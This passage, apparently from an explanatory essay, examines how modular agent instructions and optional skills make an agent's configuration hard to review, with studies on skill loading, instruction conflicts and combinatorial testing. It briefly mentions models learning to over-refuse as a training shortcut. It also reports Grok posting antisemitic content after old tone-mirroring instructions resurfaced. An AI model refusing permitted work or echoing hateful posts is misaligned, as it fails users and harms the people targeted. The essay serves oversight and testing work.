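| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 46.4% |

These are seven of the 18 pairings. Newer models may well do better, and the top row shows that near-certainty is possible. But a run counted if the agent opened even one skill, and 64 of the 87 tasks came with at least two, so the chance that an agent loaded the whole approved set could be considerably lower.

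Agents given a larger collection of skills can differ widely in how many they load. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) installed 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and had agents carry out 40 audits. GPT-5.5 in Codex loaded at least one skill in all 40 and used 27 different skills overall. In some audits it loaded skills one after another as it reached the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code loaded none in any audit, although in SkillsBench the same model had opened a relevant skill in 83.9% of its runs in OpenHands.

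The two studies disagree about what determines whether a skill gets loaded. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model matters most and the harness has little influence. But their evidence on harnesses comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which loaded a skill in just one of 120 audits across three harnesses, and a model that almost never loads skills is a poor test of the harness's effect. The gap between harnesses for Gemini 3.1 Pro in SkillsBench, 90.4% against 54.0%, is better evidence. It suggests that a skill that loads reliably in one product may not do so in another.

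Eighty-three skills have 2⁸³ subsets, or about 10²⁵, before counting the different orders in which the agent could load them. Someone could in principle list these subsets, but the list would be useless for approval because no rule specifies which subset a given run will use.

Testing can estimate the probabilities, but it takes many runs. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for 20,400 trials on this question. It calculates that a tester needs 59 runs in a row without a miss to be 95% confident that an agent loads a skill more than 95% of the time. That result covers only one task, in one wording, with one model and one harness. Failures also compound when a job needs several skills. If an agent makes four independent choices and gets each right 60% of the time, it loads all four skills in about 13% of runs, rising to about 66% if it gets each right 90% of the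 time.

An agent that skips a skill may still do the job well, but skipping is a problem for approval because the reviewer can't know in advance whether the run will include the approved instructions.

### Making the space smaller

A team halves the number of texts each time it removes an independent yes/no condition, which it can do by always including the module, deleting it, or fixing the setting for everyone. In the worked example, an organisation that fixed every setting except the git repository and the non-interactive session would have four texts left, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon.

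In July 2026, Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced some specific rules with general ones. For example, an instruction to match the surrounding code replaced strict limits on code comments. The shorter prompt is easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily have 80% fewer configurations, because deleting a section that always appears leaves the number of combinations unchanged. Coding evaluations also may not detect changes in other behavior that a reviewer cares about, such as whether the agent asks before it deletes files.

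Anthropic also moved its instructions on verification and code review out of the prompt and into skills that the model can choose to load. Certain tool definitions now enter the context only after the agent searches for them. A reviewer who could previously find the verification guidance in the prompt can now only estimate how often the model will load it. The move saves space in the context, but a somewhat larger set of predictable texts may be better for approval than a smaller prompt with unpredictable additions.

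A model can start with a lot to read even when the system prompt is short. In an empty project, Lee and colleagues asked Claude Code to reply with "OK". The first call to Claude Sonnet 5.5 contained about 19,400 tokens, including the system prompt and tool definitions. The same request through Pi, a minimal open-source harness, contained 2,300 tokens.

Reducing the number of skills is probably the easiest improvement. In SkillsBench, skills raised the success rate by 19.0 percentage points on tasks that came with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The tasks differed in other ways, so the extra skills may not have caused the smaller gain, but there is little sign that agents need a large collection. Three skills have only eight possible subsets, so a team can test each one.

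If an approval depends on an instruction, a team can take away the model's choice of whether to load it. Lee and colleagues suggest supplying the procedure directly or requiring the agent to invoke the skill. Supplying the text is safer because the model might not follow the requirement. For example, if the reviewer approved the agent on the understanding that it runs the tests before declaring its work complete, that instruction belongs in the project instruction file, though it will use a few tokens in every session, even when it isn't needed.

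## How instructions change one another's effect

A reviewer who approves each module separately assumes that the modules don't affect one another. This often holds well enough. For example, a module on git workflow probably has little to do with one on the user's preferred language. But the assumption can fail in several ways, and a reviewer who reads modules one at a time will miss most of them.

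An interaction is an effect that appears only when particular modules occur together. A tester can measure one with four sets of runs. Let *q* be the agent's average result on some measure, such as the share of tasks it completes. The interaction between modules A and B is:

*I* = *q*(A and B) − *q*(A alone) − *q*(B alone) + *q*(neither)

If *I* is zero, the two effects add up. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with neither module, 82% with A and 81% with B. If the modules don't interact, it should complete 83% with both. If it completes 75% instead, *I* is −8 percentage points. Two reviewers could each have approved a module that helps on its own, even though the agent does worse with both than with neither.

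### Contradictions, copies and missing modules

Contradictions are the easiest interactions to recognise, because many become obvious once somebody reads the modules side by side. When Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Such conflicting messages came from the system prompt, skills and users. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, so someone reviewing only one of the sources would have no reason to object.

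Whether two rules contradict each other can depend on when each one applies. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two spreadsheet skills. One recommends the Python library openpyxl for editing formulas and formatting, and the other requires the agent to audit workbooks using only Python's standard library. An agent can follow both because editing and auditing are separate phases. If an editor shortens the skills and drops the mention of phases, the skills become contradictory. Other rules are compatible in principle but in tension, such as preferences for concise code and for extensive explanatory comments.

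Copies of the same rule cause a less visible problem because they tend to diverge. Claude Code's system prompt used to repeat instructions from the tool descriptions because earlier models sometimes needed the repetition. For example, a project file might require the agent to run the full test suite before each commit, while a skill requires it to run the relevant tests. Both may have started as one rule, and the reviewer of each file believes they have approved it. But the agent gets the strict version, the loose version or both, depending on which modules load. If someone later corrects only one copy, the other still applies whenever its module loads.

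A module can also depend on another module that is absent. Anthropic recommends that teams with special verification instructions put them in a skill and refer to it from the project instruction file. This keeps the project file short, but the reference only helps if the skill is installed and the model loads it. The worst cases probably involve missing definitions and exceptions. For example, one module might tell the agent to delete temporary files when it finishes, while another defines which files count as temporary. Without the definition, the agent has permission to delete more than anyone approved.

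Huang and colleagues measured the effects of some of these problems. They had a model solve 164 short programming tasks under instructions built from 12 rules of coding practice, and repeated each condition 20 times.

| Instructions in the context | Tasks solved |
| :- | -: |
| A single skill | 82.3% |
| Skills with competing preferences | 77.6% |
| Skills with redundant instructions | 75.8% |
| Skills with incompatible requirements | 71.6% |
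| All three problems together | 63.1% |

Redundancy did slightly more damage than competing preferences, although repeating a rule looks harmless. The three separate losses add up to 21.9 points and the combined loss was 19.2, so the damage was close to additive. Some of the damage may come simply from the amount of instruction. In a related test with four skills, raising the total number of requirements from 20 to 140 cut the share of tasks solved from 70.6% to 27.9%. The researchers also wrote these skills for the experiment, and skills that a team has chosen to use together should clash less often.

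### Influence between unrelated modules

A reviewer who has the right modules open can see contradictions, copies and missing references in the text. Modules on unrelated subjects might also influence one another, which would be much harder to spot.

One instruction can change the effect of another because of how language models process text. As a model processes each token, a mechanism called attention draws in information from other tokens in the context, giving more weight to some than to others. The weight on text in a distant section may be tiny, but the mechanism does not force it to zero. A heading between two sections does not block attention, because the model processes the heading as text too. Models often treat sections under different headings separately, but this is a tendency learned from many documents in which headings separate topics.

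In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested whether such influence occurs in a real product. They used career-ops, an open-source agent that evaluates job advertisements for a candidate. Its behavior comes from 18 instruction files, and it uses scoring rules to rate each job from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. Lin and Liu studied the dimension that measures how well the candidate's CV matches the job.

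Their definition compares each job with itself. Let *M* be the original set of modules and *M′* the same set after an edit that isn't supposed to affect the score. Let *s*(*x*; *M*) be the score for job description *x*. The shift is the average over all jobs:

Δ = average of [*s*(*x*; *M′*) − *s*(*x*; *M*)]

Lin and Liu count an edit as leaking into the score if the 95% confidence interval for Δ excludes zero. The comparison is paired, so it doesn't matter that some jobs suit the candidate much better than others.

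They tried three edits. The first added a 200-line module about evaluating recipes. The second added a "Professional Chef" entry, with a note on culinary jobs, to a shared table of job types and their identifying keywords. The third changed heading levels, emoji markers and section order without changing the meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each of 12 job descriptions three times under each edit and three times with the original instructions, for a total of 144 trials.

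| Version of the instructions | Average score | Shift | 95% interval |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Original | 2.72 | | |
| Recipe module added | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.11 |
| Chef entry added | 2.89 | +0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Formatting changed | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.25 to 0.08 |

The chef entry raised the average score, and 8 of the 12 jobs moved up, though none of the 12 had anything to do with cooking. The other two edits had no detectable effect. No edit changed the agent's final recommendation for any job.

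The shift is small, about a seventh of the standard deviation of scores across jobs. Lin and Liu argue that small shifts still matter when scores feed into a ranking, because the outcome can change without any job crossing a threshold. That is plausible here because the scores didn't all change by the same amount. If every score had risen by 0.17, the ranking would have stayed the same.

The statistical evidence is also thin. With 12 jobs, the effect size that Lin and Liu report corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05 in an ordinary paired t-test. That would be borderline for a single comparison, but they made three, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017, though they treat the chef edit as the primary test and the others as controls. They also announce a second set of tests with such a correction but report no results for them. The experiment covers only one model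 and one agent.

A bigger problem is that the chef entry had some connection to the score. Lin and Liu chose the CV score as their outcome because it depends more directly than any other dimension on the table they edited. A reviewer who knew how the modules were connected might have predicted some effect. The recipe module, which was much longer and unrelated to job evaluation, made no detectable difference. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that an irrelevant entry in a shared table can change a score, but weak evidence that any module can influence any other.

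A larger study supports a related claim, that an instruction can do harm without contradicting anything. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that a model had already solved. From each correct answer they derived five requirements that it already met, such as having a certain length or containing a certain keyword. They then added these requirements to the task and ran the model again. The old answer would still have been correct, so a perfectly robust model would have solved every task again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models, solving 91.4% again on average across mathematics, question answering and programming. The weakest model solved 64.1% again.

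The added requirements caused only part of that loss. In a control on mathematics tasks, Qi and colleagues reworded each task to match the length of the version with added requirements, but without adding any. Six models lost an average of 5.4% of their successes after this rewording, compared with 10.6% when the requirements were added. About half of the loss would therefore have occurred with any rewording of that length. Attention to the requirements was also higher in failed answers than in successful ones, which is consistent with the requirements distracting the model but doesn't prove it.

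### The length limit of April 2026

In the best-known case in a widely used agent, Anthropic added a harmless-looking line to Claude Code's system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. The line required the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. While investigating complaints about quality, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

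Anthropic states in its summary that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". That would be an interaction, but the experiment it describes can't show one. Removing the line (A) from a prompt that also contains the other changes (B) measures *q*(A and B) − *q*(B alone), which is the effect of A when B is present. To find out whether A would have been harmless without B, Anthropic would also need *q*(A alone) and *q*(neither). It may have run those tests without publishing them. It also doesn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or report how many other evaluations showed no drop.

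This case is a problem for approval whether or not the instructions interacted. A person reading the line would have understood every word and probably expected shorter messages, but not worse code. Weeks of testing didn't reveal the decline in code quality because the first set of evaluations was too narrow.

Anthropic wrote the line to curb Opus 4.7, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also received it. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the model concerned. This is sensible, but each restriction adds an inclusion condition, which increases the number of configurations.

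### Good skills on the wrong details

The user's request is also part of the context, and no reviewer can read it in advance. A skill that looks fine on its own can still go wrong when combined with a particular request.

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 307 pairs of runs on the same task in which one skill went with a worse result. The researchers took tasks from SkillsBench and a second benchmark of software tasks, and added similar skills from public sites so that each task had up to six alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the tasks with different skills and with none. In 125 cases, the agent failed with the skill but succeeded without it or with a different one. In the other 182, it succeeded both times, but the run with the skill took more than twice as much time or used more than twice as many tokens.

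| What went wrong in the 125 failures | Cases |
| :- | -: |
| The agent got a required element wrong | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The skill led to an unsuitable software environment | 13 |
| The skill's procedure was too long to finish | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

A reviewer who only asked whether each skill was relevant would have caught very few of these. In one case, the task was to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent gave the plain ratio, so its figures were a hundred times too small. In another, the user wanted four kinds of settings to be adjustable, but the skill's example showed three, and the agent built only those. The example was accurate and useful, but the agent treated it as a complete list.

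Many of the expensive runs came from advice that reviewers tend to like. An instruction to verify everything thoroughly, for example, is easy to approve but can double the cost of a small task. Of the 182 cases, 67 involved excessive testing and checking after the main work was done.

These numbers don't give a failure rate, because Dong and colleagues went looking for failures and kept 307 of 665 candidates. In SkillsBench as a whole, skills help on average. In 87 of the 125 failures, the successful comparison run used another skill rather than no skill, so those cases show only that one skill did worse than another. Each comparison also rests on single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

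### Old instructions that return through code

Text that nobody meant to include can also change the effect of approved instructions. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a July 7 update to an "upstream code path", which unexpectedly put deprecated instructions back into the prompt and was live for 16 hours. According to The Decoder, xAI found that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

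An instruction to match the tone of a conversation is harmless in most conversations but dangerous when the other posts are hateful. A reviewer who had read only the current instruction files would not have known the instruction was there. As with Claude Code's caching bug, a code change had altered what the model received.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder describes similar wording in the faulty prompt. The old instructions, the deliberate change or the two together could have caused the posts, and xAI's account doesn't separate them. xAI removed the deprecated code and began publishing the new system prompt on GitHub. That helps outsiders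 check what xAI intended, although a published file would not by itself have revealed text that the code added later.

### How reliably models resolve conflicts

This would matter less if models resolved conflicts the way a sensible employee would. Anthropic describes the clashing instructions about comments and reports that Claude can generally work out what the user wants, although it has to think more carefully first. Anthropic gives no figures, but the claim is credible because people often give each other slightly inconsistent instructions, and a capable reader can usually tell what they meant.

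Developers also train models to follow an order of priority. OpenAI ranks system instructions first, then those from the developer, the user and tools. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard to train. A model may break a rule because it misjudged the priority or because it wasn't able to follow the rule. Conflicts can also be subtle, and models can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut.

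Strong models now do well when a user openly challenges a system instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 such conflicts. The models followed the system instruction 84.6% of the time on average, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. On a set of direct challenges, adding clauses to a plainly stated rule, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Models followed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time.

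Weaker models differ far more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on conflicting instructions about, for example, language and format. Depending on the model, they followed the system instruction between 10% and 96% of the time, even though every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. A set of instructions that one model handles correctly may therefore produce the opposite behavior after a team switches models.

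Ranking sources also leaves many conflicts unresolved, because a harness often puts many modules into the same system prompt, where they have the same rank. One remedy is to label each instruction with its own priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels and no attempts to trick the model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

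Those scores understate how often models followed individual instructions, because a model passed a task only if it satisfied every instruction that should have won. A model that got each of six instructions right 87% of the time, independently, would pass 43% of tasks. Even with the number of winning instructions held constant, though, moving from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts lowered the pass rate by between 7 and 24 points, depending on the model. Thinking longer raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the programming tasks from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. The same approved text can therefore have quite different effects at different effort settings, and Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort twice in the spring of 2026.

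Without labels, the order of conflicting instructions can decide which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. Harnesses often order text to suit caching, so a developer who reorders modules to save money might reverse which of two conflicting instructions the model follows without changing the wording of either.

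Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these tests, and they probably resolve conflicts better. But the reviewer still has to predict which instruction the model will follow, and the agent's output may give little sign that there was a conflict. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count.

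## Testing a sample of configurations

If a team can't tell from reading two instructions how a model will handle them together, it has to run the agent to find out. It can't run every configuration, and trying only the ones that come to mind leaves gaps that are hard to describe afterwards. Combinatorial testing is an established way to choose a small sample in which every small combination of settings occurs at least once.

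### Covering every pair of settings

A sample has *t*-way coverage if, for any *t* settings, every combination of their values occurs in at least one tested configuration. For example, if the settings are on/off and *t* = 2, every pair of settings must be tested with both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. A covering array is a table that lists such a sample, with one column per setting and one row per configuration.

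The smallest covering array for pairs of four yes/no settings has five rows, while testing every combination would take 16. The pattern below comes from *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Its columns are labelled with four independent settings from the Claude Code example.

| Test | Memory | Git repository | Ask-user tool | Non-interactive session |
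| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| 3 | Off | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | On | Off | Off | Off |

For any two columns, test 1 has both settings on, one other test has only the first on, another has only the second on, and the remaining two have both off. The array doesn't cover every combination of three settings. For example, no test has memory and the git repository on with the ask-user tool off.

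A tester would use the method like this:

1. List the settings, the possible values of each, and any combinations that can't occur.
2. Choose *t*, usually 2 or 3.
3. Generate an array with a program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers one called ACTS that handles values of *t* from 2 to 6.
4. Run the same tasks in every configuration in the array.
5. If a configuration fails, run variations of it to find out which settings are responsible.

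For pairs of independent yes/no settings, mathematicians know the smallest possible number of tests exactly. According to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, *k* settings need the smallest *n* for which

C(*n* − 1, ⌈*n*/2⌉) ≥ *k*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the brackets mean rounding up. C(5, 3) is 10, so six configurations cover all pairs of 10 settings. C(7, 4) is 35, so eight configurations are enough for up to 35 settings.

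Six tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two settings among 10. All 10 settings are on in the first test. Each setting is also on in exactly two of the other five tests, and no two settings share the same pair of tests. This works for 10 settings because five tests form exactly 10 pairs. Any two settings are then both on in the first test, and because their pairs differ, each is on in some test where the other is off. Their two pairs include at most four of the five tests, so both settings are off in at least one.

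Covering larger combinations takes more tests. Ten settings need 12 tests to cover all triples and 24 to cover all combinations of four. For combinations of five, Lawrence and colleagues give a range of 48 to 56, because nobody had found the exact minimum. For a fixed *t*, though, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Going from 10 settings to 35 multiplies the number of configurations by more than 33 million but adds two tests for covering all pairs.

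These numbers assume that every combination can occur. In the ten-setting example, no prompt contains both the fork wording and the exploration section, so a ready-made six-row array would include at least one impossible prompt. Deleting that row could leave other pairs untested. Serra and colleagues show that constraints can change the minimum in either direction. Five independent settings need six tests, but in one of their examples, forbidding two particular pairs reduces the number to five, and forbidding a third brings it back to six. A forbidden pair doesn't need a test, but it restricts how the remaining pairs can share tests. Finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Practical tools therefore often produce an array slightly larger than necessary.

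Settings can also have more than two values. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One constraint leaves 34 of the 36 combinations valid, and nine tests cover every valid pair of values. Nine is the minimum, because the operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs.

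The guarantee an array gives depends on how the tester divides the system into settings. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies the method to AI models that answer questions about images, makes this point about altered images and questions. If every altered image is a value of one setting and every altered question a value of another, covering all pairs means testing every image with every question. Splitting each alteration into separate settings for type and strength makes the array smaller but the guarantee weaker. Similarly, someone testing an agent could treat the output style as one setting with several values, or use separate settings for its tone and for whether it removes the programming guidance.

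### How many settings a fault needs

Covering pairs or triples of settings is useful only if few faults depend on more settings than that. The evidence that this holds for conventional software is fairly good. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of those studies, which covered recalls of medical devices, 109 cases had enough detail to analyze. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws in those cases, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

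Later summaries report similar findings. Qin and colleagues say that testing all pairs can detect over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Kacker and Kuhn state in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (2016) that nobody had reported a failure involving more than six interacting variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls covering all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

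Bugs that depend on a program's configuration follow a similar pattern. *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) describes 98 bugs that Wąsowski's group collected from Linux, Apache, BusyBox and the 3D-printer software Marlin. The researchers counted how many features had to be on or off for each bug to occur.

| Features involved | Linux bugs | Bugs in all four systems |
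| :- | -: | -: |
| One | 8 | 41 |
| Two | 22 | 35 |
| Three | 9 | 17 |
| Four | 1 | 1 |
| Five | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 98 |

Three features or fewer were enough to trigger 95% of the bugs. But Abal and colleagues picked the bugs by hand from developers' fixes, aiming for variety, so the percentages don't estimate how common each kind of bug is.

All of this evidence also has a bias that is hard to remove. A bug enters the records only after somebody has noticed and understood it. A bug that occurs only with a particular combination of eight settings is rare and hard to diagnose, so the records probably undercount such bugs.

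NASA's Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's operations without human intervention, is the program in these studies most like an AI agent. Kuhn and colleagues report that tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two classes of bugs in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Such tests are still useful, but these results are much less reassuring than the figure for medical devices.

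### A program tested in every configuration

Most comparisons of sampling methods rely on bugs that people already know about. In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by testing every configuration of a real product, JHipster, which generates the code for a web application from a developer's choices of database, login method, build tool and so on. Like a harness, JHipster works from templates with conditional parts. The team generated the application for each of the 26,256 configurations, then compiled and built it and ran its tests.

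Of these, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. The researchers then found six combinations of features that always led to failure, five with two features and one with four. They state that these six explain 99.1% of the failures, but their counts, 9,134 of 9,376, give 97.4%. They attribute the other 242 failures to network errors and problems with the build tools, so the six combinations account for practically all the faults in JHipster itself.

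The most damaging fault affected 3,519 configurations. It occurred when a developer chose the MariaDB database with the build tool Gradle, because a template omitted a required component. The rarest fault affected 128 configurations and occurred when the MongoDB database was combined with social media login. The four-feature fault occurred when a developer chose MariaDB, a single-application design, the packaging tool Docker, and no search engine.

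Halin and colleagues knew all six faults, so they could compare how many each sampling method would have found. The table gives averages for methods that involve chance. Dissimilarity sampling picks configurations that differ from one another as much as possible.

| Configurations tested | Coverage array | Random sample | Dissimilarity sample |
| -: | :- | -: | -: |
| 8 | 2 faults (single settings) | 2.18 | 2.14 |
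| 41 | 5 faults (pairs) | 4.49 | 4.70 |
| 126 | 6 faults (triples) | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| 374 | 6 faults (combinations of four) | 5.58 | 4.62 |

The array for pairs missed only the four-feature fault. The array for triples caught that fault by luck, since covering all triples also covers many combinations of four features. Random sampling did nearly as well because most of the faults affected hundreds or thousands of configurations. Random sampling is much less dependable for the rarest fault, which was present in about 0.5% of configurations. A tester would need roughly 600 random configurations for a 95% chance of including that fault, while the array for pairs was certain to include it with only 41.

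JHipster's developers had been testing 12 configurations that they considered representative, and these revealed none of the six faults. Twelve random configurations would have revealed 2.7 of them on average.

Turning on every feature except one at a time also did badly on JHipster. The 98 bugs that Abal and colleagues collected suggest this method, because 94 of them required at most one feature to be off. But on JHipster, 34 configurations of this kind found an average of 2.4 faults, while 12 random configurations found more. This is probably because many JHipster options are alternatives, such as the choice of database, so a tester can't turn them all on together.

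Testing every configuration took 4,376 hours of computing time, spread over 80 machines and four nights, and 5.2 terabytes of disk space. Building the test system took eight person-months. The computing time averaged ten minutes per configuration, so the 126 configurations that found every fault would have needed about 21 hours.

JHipster may be an unusually favorable case for sampling. *Evaluating T-wise testing strategies in a community-wide dataset of configurable software systems* (Ferreira, Vale and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 versions of t-way sampling on 30 programs. The most effective version found only 30.62% of the known faults. The known faults were those that at least one of the compared methods had found, so different samples must have exposed quite different faults. A team that tests one array and finds no faults should keep this low detection rate in mind.

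### Faults that need more settings than they seem to

A tester can cover every pair of settings and still miss a fault that appears to involve only two. Krieter, Thüm and colleagues (2022), in *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems*, show this with slightly altered file-transfer code from BusyBox. One line creates a variable for the block size, and the program includes it only if the block-size feature is on. Another line prints the variable, and the program includes it only if debugging is on. The program therefore can't compile if debugging is on and the block-size feature is off.

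The fault needs four settings: debugging on, block size off, file transfer on, and at least one of downloading and uploading on. Only the first two are apparent from the lines themselves. The other two matter because both lines sit inside a larger block, which the program includes only when those settings hold.

Krieter and colleagues generated a sample of seven configurations that covers every pair of settings, so one of them has debugging on and block size off. But file transfer is also off in that configuration, so the program leaves out the whole block of code that contains the fault. The sample therefore covers the pair of settings without testing the two pieces of code that conflict.

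They propose covering combinations of code instead of combinations of settings. For each piece of code, a tool works out the presence condition, which is the rule for when the program includes that piece. It then chooses configurations so that every pair of pieces occurs in all possible ways: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. This can also save work, because many combinations of settings produce the same code. On 27 real systems, the resulting samples were mostly smaller than ordinary ones.

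The same correction makes sense for agents. For example, if Claude Code's agent tool is off, switching on the verification agent tests nothing. A tester should therefore count the combinations of modules that appear in the assembled text, rather than the combinations of settings. This is easy because the harness can assemble the text without calling the model.

### When the same configuration passes and fails

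A JHipster configuration with one of the six faults fails every time, but an agent given the same instructions and request may do a task correctly nine times and get it wrong the tenth. One run per row of a covering array is therefore far too few.

Suppose a combination of modules makes the agent fail in one run out of ten. The chance that *n* runs with that combination all succeed is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. A tester therefore needs 29 runs of the combination to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

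Random configurations take longer because most of them don't contain the combination. If the failure occurs only when three particular settings are on, and each is on in half of the runs, only one run in eight has all three. The chance of a failure in each run is 1/8 × 1/10 = 1/80, so the tester needs about 239 runs. For ten independent settings, the table compares this with running every row of the smallest covering array 29 times.

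| Settings the failure needs | Random runs for a 95% chance | Rows in the array | Array runs, 29 per row |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 59 | 2 | 58 |
| 2 | 119 | 6 | 174 |
| 3 | 239 | 12 | 348 |
| 4 | 478 | 24 | 696 |

Random sampling does better than an array when two or more settings are involved. An array's main advantage is that it includes every combination at least once. That advantage shrinks when each combination needs dozens of runs, because random sampling then spreads the runs fairly evenly. Arrays are still better for failures that happen every time, and for combinations that rarely arise at random, such as the one behind the rarest fault in JHipster.

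A tester can also combine the two approaches. Serra and colleagues show that if all settings are independent, an array still covers every pair after someone swaps its columns or exchanges on and off within a column. A tester could therefore run 29 different versions of the array once each, instead of running the same six configurations 29 times. Every pair would still appear in at least 29 runs, and the sample would include many more triples.

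These calculations assume that the agent otherwise never fails. That may be reasonable for a glaring error, such as deleting a user's files without asking. It's unrealistic for code quality, because agents fail some coding tasks under any instructions. If a combination raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, a single failure is almost no evidence that the combination is at fault. The tester has to compare failure rates, and by a standard calculation needs about 200 runs with the combination and 200 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an interaction of the same size, beyond the separate effects of the two modules, takes about four times as many runs in total. Detecting a drop of three percentage points in the success rate could take thousands of runs. Sampling is therefore much better at finding occasional serious errors than slight declines in quality.

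It is also uncertain whether agent failures usually result from combinations of only a few settings. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, says combinatorial testing assumes this, but the evidence comes from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues limited their conclusion to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. An agent's context depends heavily on such sequences because the harness adds instructions as the agent works.

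Some agent failures may come from the amount of text rather than any particular combination of modules, as in the test by Huang and colleagues with up to 140 requirements. No small set of modules would explain such a failure, and an array in which each setting is on about half the time may contain few very long prompts. A tester should therefore include the longest possible prompt in any sample.

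Skills are also hard to test because the model decides whether to load them. A tester can put a skill's text directly into the context, but that doesn't reproduce when or why the model would have loaded it. The tester can instead let the agent choose, record which skills it loads in each run, and then work out which combinations the sample covered. Covering combinations that the model rarely chooses may take many runs.

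### Which configurations to sample

The calculations so far treat all configurations alike. A team could instead concentrate on the ones people use or the ones where a failure would do the most harm.

Uniform sampling gives every valid configuration the same chance of selection, so it is good at finding faults in unusual set-ups nobody thought to try. But the tester has to decide what counts as a configuration. In the ten-setting example, flipping a coin for each setting would turn the agent tool off in half of the tests, and those tests would all use the same one of the seven versions of the subagent instructions. Choosing uniformly among the distinct texts avoids this. Even then, the failure rate in the sample is an average over all possible texts, most of which may never run.

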